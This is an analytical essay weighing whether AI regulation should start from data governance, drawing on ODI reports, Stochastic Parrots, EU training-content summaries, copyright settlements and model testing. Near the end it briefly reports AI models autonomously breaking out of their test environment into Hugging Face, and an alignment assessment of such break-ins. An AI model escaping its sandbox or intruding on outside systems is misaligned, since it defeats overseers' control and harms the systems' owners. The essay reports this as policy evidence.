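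Privacy can also obstruct accountability, as Zimeta found when she tried to trace the record of her own harassment complaint. Similarly, an auditor investigating why a hospital's software failed may need records that the hospital promised patients it would delete.

### An ESG report for an AI supplier

Zimeta complains that the digital economy has no equivalent of ESG reporting. The largest technology companies already publish ESG reports, so she presumably means that these don't cover the harms she has just listed, such as coercive surveillance. She doesn't say what a better report would contain. The table shows what one could contain for the company selling the hospital its software, based on the concerns in her article and the ODI's work.

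| Subject | What the company would publish | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Where each dataset came from, and the consent or law that permitted its use | Data brokers may not pass on the original terms |
| People in the data | Their make-up compared with the hospital's patients, and any known gaps | Some clinics never recorded ethnicity |
| Objections | How many people complained, and what the company did | A low number may mean that few people knew |
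| Performance | Error rates for each group, and serious incidents | The hospital sees the outcomes, and the company may not |
| Environment | Energy and water used to train and run the model | A cloud provider may hold the figures |
| Customers and workers | Sales for surveillance, and the pay of contract workers | Commercial secrecy |

A hospital could use such a report to reject a supplier that couldn't explain where its data came from. Part of the first row is already law in the EU, which since August 2025 has required firms releasing new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. That rule wouldn't apply to a narrow product like the hospital's.

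ESG reporting is a shaky model, however, and Zimeta had reason to know this because she had opened an ODI roundtable on ESG data about climate risk and modern slavery in September 2021, two years before the article. According to the ODI, she asked, among other things, what part assurance, or independent checking, should play. Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's vice-president, asked whether reporting that measures change differs from reporting that changes behaviour. Alice Eckstein of the anti-slavery project Delta 8.7 asked how to get organisations to share information that doesn't flatter them. Stiglich and Davies later described a more technical problem. Companies have to assemble their supply-chain figures from many sources that differ in detail and frequency.

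An AI supplier's report would have all of these faults. A good average could also hide a serious failing. If a ratings agency gave the six subjects in the table equal weight, a company could take patient records without permission and still rate well because it ran its computers on wind power. ESG reports are also largely for investors, who may not mind a practice that patients would hate.

Requiring fixed measures, outside auditors with access to the company's records, and penalties for false statements would address much of this. A voluntary report without them would probably do little. Even a good report would depend on someone collecting and checking the figures, including energy figures, which are unrelated to training data. Zimeta's proposal therefore adds some support for the weaker claim, since regulators need well-governed data about AI companies as well as inside their models.

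### Learning by trial

Zimeta led the project behind *Experimentalism and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, and Lucas Stiglich and Matt Davies were the report's lead authors. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a popular name for the current wave of automation built on data and AI. The Open Data Institute says it worked with 18 partner organisations between spring 2021 and summer 2022 to hold nine roundtables, which brought together about 250 experts.

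Policymakers usually identify a need, design a policy, carry it out and later evaluate it. Stiglich and Davies think new uses of data strain this sequence because decisions based on data quickly produce more data, evidence from one setting may not hold in another, and a small mistake in looking after data can have much larger effects later. They therefore want policymakers to design, carry out and evaluate policy in parallel, adjusting it as they learn. They call this experimentalism and distinguish it from running controlled experiments, though it may include them. Their example is the British medicines regulator, which approved Covid-19 vaccines quickly by running some tests and approval stages in parallel.

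The hospital could work in the same way. The software could run on one ward for three months without showing staff its warnings, while researchers compared the warnings with what happened to the patients. The hospital could then correct the recording errors this exposed, show the warnings to staff and extend the trial to other wards. If a regulator demanded evidence of the software's effects before permitting any trial, nobody could collect that evidence.

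This approach is hard to reconcile with a demand to settle all the data rules first, because some problems appear only after launch. Once nurses act on the warnings, patients who would have got worse recover, and the new records make accurate warnings look like false alarms. If the company retrains the program on those records, the program may learn to treat real danger signs as harmless. Cleaning the original archive could not have prevented this. Decisions here also change the data, which the image of data governance as a foundation doesn't capture.

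But before the trial starts, the hospital has to decide which patients' data it may use, who can stop the trial and who compensates anyone it harms. Stiglich and Davies stress that experimentation has an ugly history for colonised and marginalised people, and Davies asks in the foreword "who is experimenting and on whom". The Open Data Institute records that Zimeta raised a related question at the first roundtable in July 2021, about what makes an experiment good, in the sense of "worth doing and done well".

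The evidence for experimentalism is thin. The project consisted of discussions, and nobody compared experimental policies with ordinary ones. The team also ruled health out of scope because the pandemic called for urgent action, so applying the idea to a hospital goes beyond what they studied. The foreword is still a valuable guide to Zimeta's own thinking. In it she approvingly quotes Ganna Pogrebna of the Alan Turing Institute, who said that "sometimes what you have is a decision problem" and not a data problem. In the Open Data Institute's *Le Guin and data questions*, from June 2022, she asked whether the right questions were shaping the new technology. She would be unlikely to put it that way if she believed that every other AI rule rests on data governance.

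Experimentalism is compatible with the more modest demand that some data rules stay fixed while others change. The consumer group Which? took roughly this position when it asked ministers to keep data protection in force throughout the AI Growth Lab's trials.

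## Generative AI and the limits of governing through data

In her 2023 article, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT, Zimeta says little about data when she discusses generative AI, and writes instead about costs, wages and researchers' priorities. Yet her concerns about data ought to apply with particular force to the companies that build chatbots. Unlike a hospital, which at least knows whose records it holds, these companies train their chatbots largely on text copied from the public web, written by people they have never dealt with.

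### What Zimeta says about generative AI

Zimeta takes her warning about costs from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic parrots" is a nickname for language models, which in the researchers' view string words together by probability without understanding them. On Zimeta's account, the researchers warned that performance gains were disproportionately small compared with the rise in running costs and environmental damage. She describes the research as led by Gebru, a computer scientist, though Gebru and Bender, a linguist, were joint first authors.

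Their main figures came from earlier research on machine translation, and they did not measure that trade-off for language models in general. The earlier research estimated that raising a standard quality score by 0.1 cost about $150,000 in computing. Training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person accounts for in 57 years. Language models have become far more capable since 2021, so the point about small gains is now mostly of historical interest.

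Zimeta also borrows the phrase "doubly punishing", and this criticism has held up better. Bender and colleagues meant that marginalised communities were the least likely to benefit from large models and the most likely to suffer the environmental consequences. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the islands' language. Better models don't resolve this criticism because it is about who benefits and who is harmed.

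Zimeta leaves out the part of Bender and colleagues' paper that would have best supported her argument, its warning about "documentation debt". This debt builds up when developers collect data without recording what it contains, until there is too much to document afterwards. Bender and colleagues want developers to budget for documentation at the start of a project, before they build a model, and to collect only as much data as that budget covers.

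Zimeta could have used Bender and colleagues' account of how data gaps arise on the web, where data seems plentiful, and how to address them. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The developers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages that LGBTQ people had written about themselves. As a remedy, Bender and colleagues suggest learning from movements to decolonize education, which turned to oral histories because colonial views dominate the written record.

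Her figures on AI research are accurate but old. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They found that 15% connected their work to a societal need and 1%, a single paper, discussed possible harms. The latest of these papers came out almost three years before ChatGPT. Because the team deliberately picked famous papers, the figures show what the field rewarded and can't represent AI research as a whole.

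Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade, which fits Zimeta's complaint that business drives the field. But they list several ideas that help researchers see their work as neutral, and one is that critics of AI are really complaining about people who use it with bad data, which they regard as an evasion. Basing all AI governance on data risks giving model developers the same excuse.

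Zimeta discusses the workers who label data, marking examples as violent or harmless, for instance, so that a model can learn the difference. Citing investigations by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian, she reports that workers in low-income countries do this often traumatising job for as little as $10 a day ($1.25 an hour over an eight-hour day), and that companies were offering it to prisoners in Finland for less than $2 an hour.

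Data governance covers whether a dataset's labels are correct and who corrects them. It could also require a company to disclose what it pays the people who label its data. But a dataset can be accurate, lawful and fully documented while those people earn $10 a day, and raising their wages is a matter for labour law.

### Why web data is harder to govern

Developers collect much of their training data by scraping, which means using a program to copy web pages. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, writes in *Data Disquiet* (2024) that outsiders know very little about where the data comes from or whether it is accurate, complete and representative. She cites a Washington Post analysis of one Google dataset, whose top three sources were a patent database, Wikipedia and Scribd, a subscription-only digital library.

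Reading the data afterwards isn't practical. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a training set of 570 gigabytes. At about six bytes a word, that is about 95 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 720 years to read it. Software can search the text, but only for things somebody has thought to look for.

Consent is even harder to obtain. The hospital can contact its patients because it has their names and addresses. A scraped page might belong to a publisher and include a quote from one person and rumors about two others, and the developer has no relationship with any of them. A website owner can tell a known crawler to stay away, but that doesn't delete the copies it has already made, and the people described on the page don't have that option.

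The third difficulty is removing data from a trained model. Each training example slightly changes many of the numbers inside a model, so deleting a document from the archive doesn't change a model already trained on it. A developer can block certain answers, which hides the information without removing it, or retrain the model without the document. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain fully whenever language and social attitudes changed, let alone whenever one person objected. The British regulator's view that removal is an unsolved problem therefore matters most for generative models.

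### Whether rules on data can bind developers

The EU's training-content summary is a test of whether disclosure rules work. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish one since August 2025, and the AI Act requires it to be "sufficiently detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline", and the law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less information about licensed data. The EU's AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026.

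Developers were slow to comply. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The count had reached 80 by early December, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page where the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, tracks and grades the summaries. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but lack one, though it calls this analysis preliminary. The table shows a selection of its grades, which run from A+ to F.

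| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published a few days after enforcement began, explains the low grades. The template has a space for the websites a developer crawled, but no developer had named them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages they took. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content. A newspaper could not tell from such a summary whether a company had used its articles.

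The top grades show that developers can fill in the form properly, but those grades went mainly to small developers that make a point of openness. A company facing copyright lawsuits has a reason to stay vague, since a detailed list would help the people suing it. Pressure on such companies is growing. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. So far, the rule has led developers to publish information, but rarely in a useful form.

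In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco approved a settlement under which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books to train its chatbot Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, 91% of which had been claimed by authors or publishers. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. The judge rejected arguments that the settlement was too small.

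So a rule about data can cost an AI developer a lot of money. However, an earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had broken the law by taking them from pirate websites. By that reasoning, a company that bought its copies could train much the same model without the authors' permission. Settlements also don't bind other courts, and there are dozens of similar cases.

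Copyright law protects people who own something in the dataset. People whose communities are missing from the data have no copyright claim, so the settlement doesn't address the data gaps that concern Zimeta most.

Buyers can also put pressure on data governance through what they purchase, but only when sellers reveal where their data came from. Beneath Zimeta's article, the magazine's editors explain that they made the illustration with Firefly because Adobe trained it on pictures from its own stock library. They accepted a narrower range of images in return.

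### Aaronson and the Open Data Institute

Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, argues that data governance and AI governance are "disconnected". She says officials have separate rules for personal data, copyrighted work and public data, but a chatbot's training set mixes all three. She complains that most attempts to regulate AI contain little about data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned data 76 times but barely addressed how to govern it.

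She includes the EU's AI Act in this complaint, which seems unfair given Article 10 and the training summaries. Her better point is that the problem crosses borders. A developer can scrape websites worldwide from one country, and governments have no shared rules on when that is legal. Some governments now restrict access to large pools of data for security reasons, which she thinks will make representative datasets harder to build.

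Aaronson says China has done the most to connect the two fields. It requires developers of generative AI to use lawful sources, have consent or another legal ground for using personal data, and take steps to make their training data more truthful, objective and diverse. As written, these rules are close to what Zimeta wants, but a government that decides which training data counts as truthful can also use that requirement for censorship, and Zimeta counts control over populations among the harms of colonialism.

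The Open Data Institute launched its data-centric AI programme in November 2023, a year after Zimeta left and two months after her article appeared. Aaronson mainly diagnoses a failure of government, while the programme promotes things an organisation can use. One is Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets so that software can read the description. Another is the INSIGHT Hub, a British collection of eye scans for training AI, where a panel that includes members of the public helps decide who gets access. The hospital's patient panel could work similarly.

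At a workshop in October 2024, participants told the institute that figures such as sample size weren't enough for transparency. They wanted to know why a developer had included some data and left other data out. Adding those reasons would improve the EU's summaries, most of which don't even list the sources.

Aaronson adds to Zimeta's case by explaining why governments neglect data, and the programme adds some tools. Neither establishes the stronger claim that data governance must come first. The institute asked only that a British AI bill, which it expected at the time, make data "equally as prominent" as models.

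### Risks that good data would leave in place

Other writers come closer to the stronger claim. Chris Riley (2025), whose organisation promotes moving personal data between online services, writes in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* that AI governance "must be grounded in the governance of the data powering it". But he sets training data aside and wants people to be able to take their chat histories from one AI company to another. This would help competition, but it is hard to see which other AI rules would depend on it.

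In GovInsider's *Why AI governance starts with data management*, Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, urges governments to list their datasets and record who maintains them. That is sensible advice for an office whose chatbot will answer questions from those datasets. But AI can misread sound data, according to the article, for example by adding claims about the climate that the energy figures don't support.

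The rule letting doctors overrule the hospital's software works even when the records are bad, which was already a problem for the stronger claim. Aaronson's *Data Disquiet* describes a real case of the same kind. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking his flight. The airline refused to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's mistake and ordered a partial refund. The tribunal had the customer's screenshot and didn't need to know what the developers had trained the chatbot on.

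Misuse also shows the limits of governing through data. The AI Act now requires companies to label deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. A fraudster can make one with a model trained only on licensed, fully documented pictures, and the victim needs the label just as much.

The hardest cases for a defender of Zimeta's view concern the abilities of the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Anthropic examined break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the European Commission was questioning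 both companies about safety incidents.

A model can learn to find security flaws in software from manuals, code and published security research, most of it accurate and lawfully available. Licensing and documenting all of this material would not remove the skill. Developers could exclude the security material from the training data, which would be a form of data governance. But programmers need the same knowledge to fix the flaws, and a capable model may work out much of it from ordinary code.

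### Starting from tests or computing power

These cases favour starting with the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A test can identify a dangerous model whether the fault lies in its data, its design or the way people use it. Testers don't have to rely on the developer's account of its sources, and they can repeat the test after every update.

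Regulators also have reason to start with computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to count than copies of a dataset. Aaronson estimates that about 20 firms have the infrastructure, money and data to build large language models. The AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Measuring computing power helps regulators decide whom to watch, but it doesn't help with small systems. The hospital's warning program would fall far below the threshold and could still fail the smaller group of patients.

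Defenders of data governance can best reply that tests are also made of data. If the questions in a safety test have leaked into the training text, the model may reproduce memorised answers, and an inspector can rule this out only if the developer kept proper records. A fairness test needs enough people from each group, with their details recorded correctly. Bender and colleagues add that an auditor must already know which groups to check. Automated tools for measuring abusive language may also be faulty, since one rated sentences as more toxic when they mentioned marginalised groups.

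This reply is strong for fairness and medical accuracy, where a poor test set would hide the faults caused by a poor training set. It is much weaker for break-ins, where the tester needs an isolated computer for the model to attack and a reliable log of what the model did. Keeping that log could be called data governance, but by the same reasoning food hygiene rests on data governance, because restaurant inspectors rely on records of fridge temperatures. If the term covers every record that a regulator might need, the stronger claim becomes true of almost any regulation and no longer helps a government decide what to do first.

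Tests and limits on computing power would help the labellers in Zimeta's article no more than data rules would. A government that shared her objection to extractive business models would also have to use labour, environmental and competition law. Part of the problem, as Aaronson describes it, is that firms with more data create more products, which bring in more data and more market power. Strict data rules could even strengthen those firms, because a company that can afford a $1.5 billion settlement can also afford licences that a smaller rival can't.
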